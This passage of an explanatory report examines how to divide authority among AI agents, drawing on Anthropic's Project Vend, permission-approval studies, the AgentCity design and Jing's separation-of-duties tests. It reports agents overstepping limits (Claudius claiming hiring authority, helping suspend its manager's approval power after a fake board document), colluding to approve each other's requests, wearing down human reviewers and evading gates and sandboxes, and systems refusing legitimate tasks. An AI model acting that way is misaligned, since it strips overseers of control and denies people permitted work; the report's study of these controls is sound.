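The figures count people who have ever written a rule, but don't show how many rules each person has or how many people later delete them. They also describe individual users, whereas a company's security department might be stricter, or might just approve things in larger batches.

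Anthropic's data suggests why permissions accumulate. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, so they evidently can say no when they stop to read. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

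Anthropic was arguing for that automated check, which it turned on by default for many users in August 2026. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. For the cloud company, this means an executor could wear down a human reviewer by asking often, without having to persuade anyone.

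The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in another Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people gave it more autonomy as they gained experience. This may be sensible if they have learned which tasks it does well.

Permissions can also shrink. In the user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people became less willing to grant access after an agent made mistakes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 research papers and open-source systems and finds that few let users edit or revoke a permission they have granted, though most of the five commercial agents it examines do. Anthropic's automated check suspends the broadest standing rules while it is on, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. So a supplier can cut back permissions that its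 customers have let accumulate, which is easier than getting every customer to change their own settings.

Two other sources measure what agents could access if permitted. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and used download counts to estimate their use. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27 percent of estimated use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Downloads don't show whether an agent called a tool or what permissions it had. Cyera, a data-security company, says that more than 80 percent of access to business software runs through fixed bundles of permissions, which companies set up once and then expand. An agent that works through an employee's account could inherit the whole bundle, including permissions the employee never uses.

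### A shopkeeper agent and its manager

Anthropic also worked with a partner company, Andon Labs, to set up a small shop in its San Francisco office, run by an AI shopkeeper called Claudius. The shop lost money in its first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which added a manager agent called Seymour Cash that Claudius had to answer to.

Claudius dealt with customers, looked for suppliers, set prices and created payment links. Cash gave it sales targets and rules, such as a minimum profit margin of 50 percent, and told it that all financial decisions needed the manager's approval. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. In the terms used for the cloud company, Claudius was the executor, Cash was both rule-maker and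 adjudicator, and people made the final decision on purchases.

Cash approved about nine in ten of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than a hundred. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Cash arrived, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management.

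Cash may have approved nine in ten of Claudius's requests because Claudius had learned how to get its way, because most of the requests were reasonable, or because both agents were too eager to please customers. Anthropic favours the last explanation, noting that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem, and a staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The two also sometimes spent the night congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Showing that Claudius was gaining influence would require evidence that Cash approved more and more requests of the same kind, but Anthropic has published only totals.

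Claudius once claimed an authority it didn't have. After hearing about thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire the staff member who had reported them as a security officer, at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authorisation to hire anyone and that the wage was illegally low. Claudius backed down, saying that the idea would need the manager's approval anyway. By 2026 Andon Labs had given other agents the power to hire because it wanted the work done, so they didn't have to seize it. According to Fortune (2026), an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco, with Andon Labs as their formal employer. A lead agent at a café advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

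The dispute over who was manager began with a vote on the manager's name. A staff member called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without any evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to give the job back to Cash.

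So for a short time the executor had chosen its own superior, much as some presidents have chosen the judges who review them. Claudius did this because it fell for a prank and confused choosing a name with filling an office, not because it wanted an easier manager. The weakness was that the executor handled the vote at all, which an executor with motives of its own could have exploited.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tested the shop in their newsroom. Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, and the reporters staged what their article, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, calls a "boardroom coup", using a fake document in which the company's board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed the news on to Cash, which accepted it after some discussion. Claudius, the executor, did help remove the check on itself here, although outsiders had deceived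 both agents and only the customers gained. Cash had no way to verify who could suspend its powers. The cloud company could avoid this by having its adjudicator accept a suspension only through a channel that the principal controls and the executor can't write to.

### Who writes the incident reports

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems. ROME's developers wrote the only account of its mining, and Anthropic chose which of Claudius's failures to publish. Both accounts are believable because they embarrass the companies that published them, but outsiders can't check what the companies left out.

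METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, was more independent of OpenAI. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cuts it mentions. The investigators used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the more than one thousand very long transcripts. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

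A good incident report can establish what happened, in what order, and who noticed, but not how often such things happen, because nobody publishes a matching count of the weeks in which nothing went wrong. It is also likely to miss slow changes, such as a rule-maker reading the executor's drafts a little less carefully each month, because people write reports when a firewall raises an alarm or a victim complains.

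None of these accounts documents a full case of aggrandizement. The closest are the two challenges to Seymour Cash, but people outside the system started both, and the overseers reversed the result of the one in Anthropic's office. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that aggrandizement hasn't happened elsewhere, given how such reports come to be written.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. Detecting aggrandizement would also require a record of how the other roles' decisions changed over time. Anthropic presumably still has Cash's rulings in date order, so an easy first step would be to plot the weekly approval rate for similar requests.

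## Budget controls, rotation and caps in designs for agent systems

Reporters could suspend Seymour Cash's powers with a fake document because only Cash's own judgement protected them. In AgentCity, the design that Ruan and Zhang published in April 2026, software enforces the limits on each role and the agents can't rewrite it. The April version contains a planned experiment and 23 hypotheses but no results, so it's unclear how well this would work. The results are due in a later revision.

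### How AgentCity divides the roles

Ruan and Zhang want to govern agents that belong to different owners and meet on the open internet, where no single company can instruct them all. The agents legislate by voting on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, which is a public record that no single participant can alter. Each contract splits a job into tasks and gives every task a budget, a deadline and a quality standard. Fixed software then runs the contract by assigning tasks, checking results and paying for them. A panel of at least five people adjudicates, and it can freeze work, penalise an agent's owner and amend the basic rules.

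The roles overlap more than this suggests. Software assigns and checks the tasks, but agents perform them, and the agents that bid for tasks also vote on the contracts. The winning bidder is therefore both an executor and a legislator. Each agent has one vote however much work it wins, so an executor with most of the tasks couldn't outvote the others. But it would know more than they do about what each task costs, which would help it argue for a bigger budget.

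AgentCity's best protection against aggrandizement is a list of settings that only people can change, including the minimum deposits, the formula for reputation scores and the thresholds for freezing an agent. Agents decide what work gets done but not how the system evaluates them. The cloud company could easily do the same by keeping the adjudicator's instructions, the storage period for logs and the executor's spending limit in a file that only the company can edit.

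The design is weaker where it relies on four "clerk" agents, which Ruan and Zhang assume are trustworthy. One of them turns approved proposals into code. If an attacker controlled both that clerk and the program it uses to produce the code, Ruan and Zhang estimate a 50 to 70 percent chance that a hidden condition would get past every check. This estimate depends on how often human reviewers would notice such a condition, a rate Ruan and Zhang assumed rather than measured.

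In March, Ruan applied the term "logic monopoly" to one agent filling every role. AgentCity uses it for the inability of outsiders to see what a whole society of agents is doing, and explicitly not for one agent's dominance over others. An executor that gains power over its adjudicator is closer to the problem in the March paper.

The two papers also propose different remedies. In the March paper, tasks run inside sealed parts of a processor that can prove which program they are running, and disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation whose members make decisions through a blockchain. AgentCity sends disputes to people and leaves sealed hardware for later work. The March paper also proposes a progressive tax on monopolies and suspends an offender's payments, whereas AgentCity limits how concentrated the work may become.

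The planned experiment runs 200 agents for 200 rounds under each of four conditions, from no rules to the complete system, with ten runs per condition. The hypotheses cover specialisation, rule-making, finished work and governance overhead. None tests whether agents that win the most work gain influence over the rules, so even confirming them all would leave the question of aggrandizement mostly open.

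### Granting, paying and freezing

In AgentCity, no task can receive more than the budget of the larger job it belongs to. If the cloud company applied this rule, an executor with 7,000 credits for the website could pass 4,000 to a helper agent for servers and 2,000 to another for the database, but it couldn't promise either of them 8,000. The helpers would face the same limit if they delegated further, so spending couldn't grow as work passed down the chain of agents. An executor could still underfund one task to favour another, so AgentCity puts the split to a vote at every level. A small company would probably find that many votes tedious and might let the rule-maker set the budget for only the largest items.

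Human funders supply the money, and the contract holds it in escrow so that the executor cannot reach it until the software has verified the work. This is an improvement on governments, where the executive usually runs the payment system. The cloud company could get most of the benefit without a blockchain by using an outside payment service. The executor would then need only a small balance for urgent purchases.

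AgentCity also makes bidders lock up a deposit of their own and lose part of it if the system catches them cheating. For cheating to be unprofitable, the deposit has to be at least

$$\frac{V}{P \times s},$$

where $V$ is what a cheat could gain, $P$ is the chance of detection and $s$ is the share of the deposit that the cheat would lose. With $V$ at $100,000, $P$ at 0.805 and $s$ at 0.33, the minimum is about $376,000, and Ruan and Zhang recommend three times as much for safety. An honest bidder gets the deposit back. But locking up $376,000 costs about $103 a day if the bidder could otherwise earn 10 percent a year on it, and Ruan and Zhang concede that this may concentrate the work among incumbents with plenty of capital. A rule meant to discipline executors could therefore strengthen the richest of them.

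The detection rate is also an assumption. If all the agents that check a result run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the rate drops to 0.48 and the minimum deposit rises to about $631,000. No deposit is large enough to deter cheating that the system can't detect at all. The prototype's deposits are a few dollars, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that the smallest would deter a theft of about ten cents.

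The software can freeze a task without the executor's cooperation. It does so if an agent makes more than 40 tool calls, the task generates more than 120 messages, or the agent's behaviour departs far enough from its usual pattern. Only people can lift the freeze. An agent with the lowest reputation triggers a general emergency stop after three freezes within 20 minutes, while one with the highest reputation triggers it after six. This might reduce false alarms, but it gives an agent that everyone trusts the most opportunity to misuse that trust.

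The cloud company would need a narrower freeze, because freezing all of the executor's money could take the website offline, which might make the adjudicator reluctant to do it. The narrower freeze could block new purchases and contracts while the payment service keeps paying for the servers already running.

The adjudicator also needs money that doesn't depend on its rulings. AgentCity's treasury pays for "governance rewards", insurance and transaction costs out of a 2 percent fee on tasks and a share of the deposits confiscated from cheats. Ruan and Zhang project monthly income of $51,000 and spending of $98,700, and expect people to adjust the settings to close the gap. If the rewards pay for adjudication, the source of the money matters as much as the shortfall, because the fee gives adjudicators a reason not to slow business down and the deposits give them a reason to find violations.

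A fixed payment from the cloud company would avoid both problems. The company could also let the adjudicator save, even though it doesn't let the executor. An adjudicator needs extra server time when a large dispute begins, and it can't use its savings to run the company's systems because it has no deployment keys.

### How much work one agent may hold

AgentCity limits concentration using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index adds up the squares of everyone's shares. Ruan and Zhang convert it into a fairness score that is 1,000 when all producers (the agents that bid for tasks) have equal shares and 0 when one producer has everything. The score must stay at or above 600.

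Suppose one of $n$ producers is much larger than the others, which split the remaining tasks equally. The most it can hold is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sqrt{0.4}.$$

With 15 producers, the limit is about 66 percent. Ruan and Zhang give about 63 percent for 15 or more and say the protection strengthens as producers join. But the formula approaches 63 percent only with very many producers, and going from 15 to 100 lowers the limit by just two points.

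The rule also allows a few producers to take nearly all the tasks. Two of the 15 producers could each hold almost 47 percent, leaving about 6 percent for the other 13, or three could split all the tasks equally. The score counts them as separate producers even if they belong to one owner or run on one model. AgentCity records who owns each agent, so it could easily calculate the score by owner instead.

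An executor that holds a large share of the work is hard to dismiss. If a producer that held 66 percent of the tasks were to leave, the others would have to do about 2.9 times as much as before. If it held 30 percent, they would have to do about 1.4 times as much, which they might manage for a while. To keep the largest of 15 producers to 30 percent, the floor would have to be about 938 instead of 600. The present limit prevents a monopoly but does little to restrain a dominant executor.

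The limit also counts all tasks equally, whatever they involve. An agent that does 5 percent of the work but holds every database password could do more damage than one that writes 60 percent of the product descriptions. The score would be useless for the cloud company, which has only one executor. The company would do better to cap combinations of permissions, for example by never letting one agent both deploy changes and delete logs.

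A cap on each agent may still leave a group of them very powerful. Ruan cites Tomašev and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that general intelligence may first appear in a network of cooperating specialised agents, none of which has it alone. If that's right, someone would also have to watch what the agents can do together.

### Letting unspent credits expire

Suppose the cloud executor receives 10,000 credits a week and spends 8,000. If it keeps everything it saves, it will have 104,000 credits after a year, enough to run for 13 weeks without a grant. If only a quarter of Sunday night's balance carries over to Monday, the balance is 2,000 credits on the first Sunday, 2,500 on the second and 2,625 on the third, and it levels off near 2,667. An executor that saves $s$ credits a week and keeps a fraction $c$ of its balance can't accumulate more than $s/(1-c)$.

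| Share that carries over | Balance on Sunday night after a year | Credits left on Monday | Time it could run without a new grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0 | None |
| A quarter | 2,667 | 667 | 14 hours |
| Half | 4,000 | 2,000 | 42 hours |
| Three-quarters | 8,000 | 6,000 | 5 days |
| All | 104,000 | 104,000 | 13 weeks |

A rule-maker that wants the executor to obey a ruling within a day or two could therefore let half the balance carry over. A cap of 12,000 credits would have the same effect here, because at most 2,000 could remain when the next 10,000 arrived. The cap is easier to check, but the rule-maker must adjust it whenever the weekly grant changes.

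The executor could get around either rule by paying for a year of server time on Sunday afternoon. The company should therefore count prepaid services as part of the balance and hold the contracts in its own name. It also shouldn't cut next week's grant just because some of this week's is unspent, since that would encourage the executor to buy things it doesn't need. Expired credits could go into a common reserve that the executor can use with the rule-maker's approval.

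Permissions can expire much faster than credits. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested approvals that cover one exact file and expire after one use. The single-use version of the system blocked all attempts to reuse an old approval, up from 77.8 percent in an earlier version. If a request needs a person's approval and nobody answers in time, the system denies it.

The drawback is the number of renewals. If 200 permissions expire every month, somebody has to consider about ten each working day. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous requests as they saw more requests. The company could reduce the load by letting unused permissions lapse without asking anyone and by making harmless ones, such as permission to read the server's temperature, last much longer.

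### Replacing the executor

AgentCity rotates its human adjudicators but not its executors. No adjudicator may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type. This makes it harder for an executor to build a relationship with one lenient adjudicator, but the executor can stay in its position indefinitely.

Executors do have to compete for each new task, which could replace rotation if newcomers had a fair chance of winning. AgentCity scores each bid as

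$$0.6 \times \text{reputation} \times \text{skill match} + 0.4 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{price}}{\text{budget}}\right).$$

An incumbent with a reputation of 0.9 that asks for 90 percent of the budget would score 0.58. A newcomer with equal skills starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it would have to ask for less than 30 percent to win. Agents with a good reputation also earn up to 25 percent more for the same task. These settings make an incumbent very hard to displace, though it's sensible to prefer agents that have done good work.

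In round 100 of their planned experiment, Ruan and Zhang will remove 20 agents with high reputations, which comes close to testing what happens without the incumbents. But in the same round they will also add 15 hostile agents and mark a finished piece of work as defective, so the results won't show how much of any disruption came from losing the incumbents.

Rotation in the cloud example would have to reset everything that gave the outgoing executor power. The company should cancel every key the executor held or created, stop its scheduled jobs and helper agents, reclaim its unspent credits, and issue the new keys itself. Memory is harder to handle because the new executor needs to know how the servers fit together but doesn't need the old one's notes on which requests the adjudicator tends to approve. The company could pass on the records the servers generate automatically and let the new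 executor treat its predecessor's notes as unverified advice.

A full reset discards the executor's experience. If a new executor needs two days to learn the system, it spends about 7 percent of its time learning under monthly rotation and about 29 percent under weekly rotation.

If the new executor is a copy of the same model with the same instructions, most of the benefit of the swap comes from the new keys, cleared memory and empty account, which the company could also get by resetting the existing agent. A copy is also likely to miss the problems that its predecessor missed. Under Ruan and Zhang's formula for checking results, if three honest checkers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 87.5 percent when their mistakes are independent, but only 50 percent when they all make the same mistakes. The same arithmetic should apply to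 three successive executors that inspect the accounts they inherit, so rotating between models from different developers would help.

The timing of a handover also affects how the executor behaves before it. The simulated kings that emptied the pool in the last round knew which round was the last. If their game could instead end at random after any round, even a selfish king would do better to hold back as long as the chance of another round was above 20 percent, because emptying the pool gains about 5 points at once and loses about 20 in each later round. (This assumes that the other players behave as before, and nobody has tested it with these models.)

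The cloud company could give its executor a one-in-four chance of being replaced each week. The average term would be four weeks, about the same as under monthly rotation, but the executor would never know that it was in its last week. The company would have to hide the draw from the executor. If it also set a maximum term of eight weeks, any executor that reached its eighth week would know it was about to leave and would have no future term to lose by misbehaving.

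Random terms leave no time for an orderly handover, so the executor has to keep its records up to date throughout its term. They also don't deter an executor that can take more in one week than it could expect to gain from all the weeks to come, so a weekly limit on its transfers would still be necessary.

### What separating the roles costs

Jing tested a system with four roles on a single Windows computer. A planner proposes an action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out what the gate approves, and an auditor later reads the log. The system runs inside a sandbox, which restricts the files it can change.

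Without any controls, 98.3 percent of 117 attempts to get around the rules succeeded. The gate and its related checks reduced this to 30.8 percent, and adding the sandbox reduced it to 7.7 percent. The company would therefore still need to limit what the executor can physically reach, even with a good adjudicator.

The last figure comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attempts on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 succeeded, which is almost the same rate. But they weren't the five that the model had predicted, so the agreement is partly luck.

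The most visible drawback was that the system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 percent. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere between about 5 and 22 percent. The gate approved all six, but the sandbox then blocked them because it allowed changes in fewer places. Much of this problem might disappear if the designer gave both the same list of allowed places. Otherwise, the company would face legitimate work failing for no obvious reason, and the participants in Uruguay were more willing to remove a check once it had blocked something.

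Keeping a complete log also slowed the system down. When eight processes wrote to the log at once, 31 percent of the records disappeared. Jing fixed this by making the processes take turns, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. The slowdown would probably be worthwhile for an adjudicator, since missing evidence is more harmful than a slow log.

Searching the log takes longer as it grows. With 50,000 entries, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds. A redesign cut this to 228 milliseconds and made recent records almost instant to find. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach that size within a month or two, and warns that somebody could deliberately slow it down by asking for very old records. An executor could similarly slow down its adjudicator by flooding the log with trivial entries.

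The gate's decisions used no language-model tokens, while a commercial model cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The models also made much worse decisions than the gate. Jing told three of them to require approval for anything dangerous, and together they let 78 percent of dangerous operations through. When a model judged the same case five times, all five answers agreed in only 49 to 71 percent of cases. An adjudicator should therefore probably use fixed rules for clear-cut questions, such as whether an action exceeds the budget, and a language model only for those that need interpretation.

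One researcher made these measurements on one computer, and the paper was still awaiting peer review. Jing also didn't test collusion, but quotes a warning from an industry analysis that agents can get around separation of duties by approving each other's requests. The benchmark exposed four faults in the software that reviewing the design had not found. AgentCity's design is complicated, so it very likely also has faults that will appear only when somebody runs it.

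### The case for a strong executor

All these controls slow the executor down, and an executor that waits for approval may act too late. Ruan and Zhang give the example of a job that uses 50 small programs, each connected to three others, for a total of 150 connections. At five minutes per connection, one person would need 12.5 hours to check them all. Four such jobs would need 50 hours of checking, although the jobs themselves might finish in under two hours.

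Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, also argues that large computer systems now fail in ways that human teams can't keep up with, and wants agents to fix faults in under a minute. Goujon's design nevertheless divides authority more than most. One layer proposes an action, another decides on it, a third issues the permission, and a checkpoint verifies the permission before anything happens. Nobody has yet shown that a system with this many steps can meet the one-minute target, and the book reports no measurements. But Jing's gate took only 4 to 6 milliseconds to make a decision when the log was empty, so automatic checks need not make a system slow.

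Waiting for review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay. Suppose a bad change would cost the company 100,000 credits and the adjudicator catches 80 percent of bad changes. On a quiet day, a ten-minute delay might cost 10 credits, so review is worthwhile if more than one change in 8,000 is bad. During an outage, the same delay might cost 1,000 credits, which raises the threshold to one in 80. It can therefore make sense to let the executor act before review in an emergency.

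This supports a temporary exception, but not a permanently stronger executor. The adjudicator can still examine emergency changes once the website is running again, when a delay would do little harm. The company could also decide in advance which emergency actions the executor may take alone. These would include restarting a server or restoring yesterday's version, but not creating an administrator account.

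The other argument for a strong executor is that it makes responsibility clearer. If one agent runs everything and the website fails, the company knows which agent to replace. With four roles, the planner may have proposed a bad change, the rules may have been too loose, or the adjudicator may have approved the change carelessly. AgentCity records each step and traces every agent to a human owner, who loses money when the agent misbehaves. This is better than relying on a single executor that keeps its own logs, because with that executor the company would know which agent to blame but might never learn what happened.

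Records of who approved what omit the harm caused by refusals. If the adjudicator refuses a security update and an intruder gets in a week later, the log may show only that the executor failed to keep the intruder out. The company should count the harm from wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, because an adjudicator held responsible only for what it approves has an incentive to refuse.
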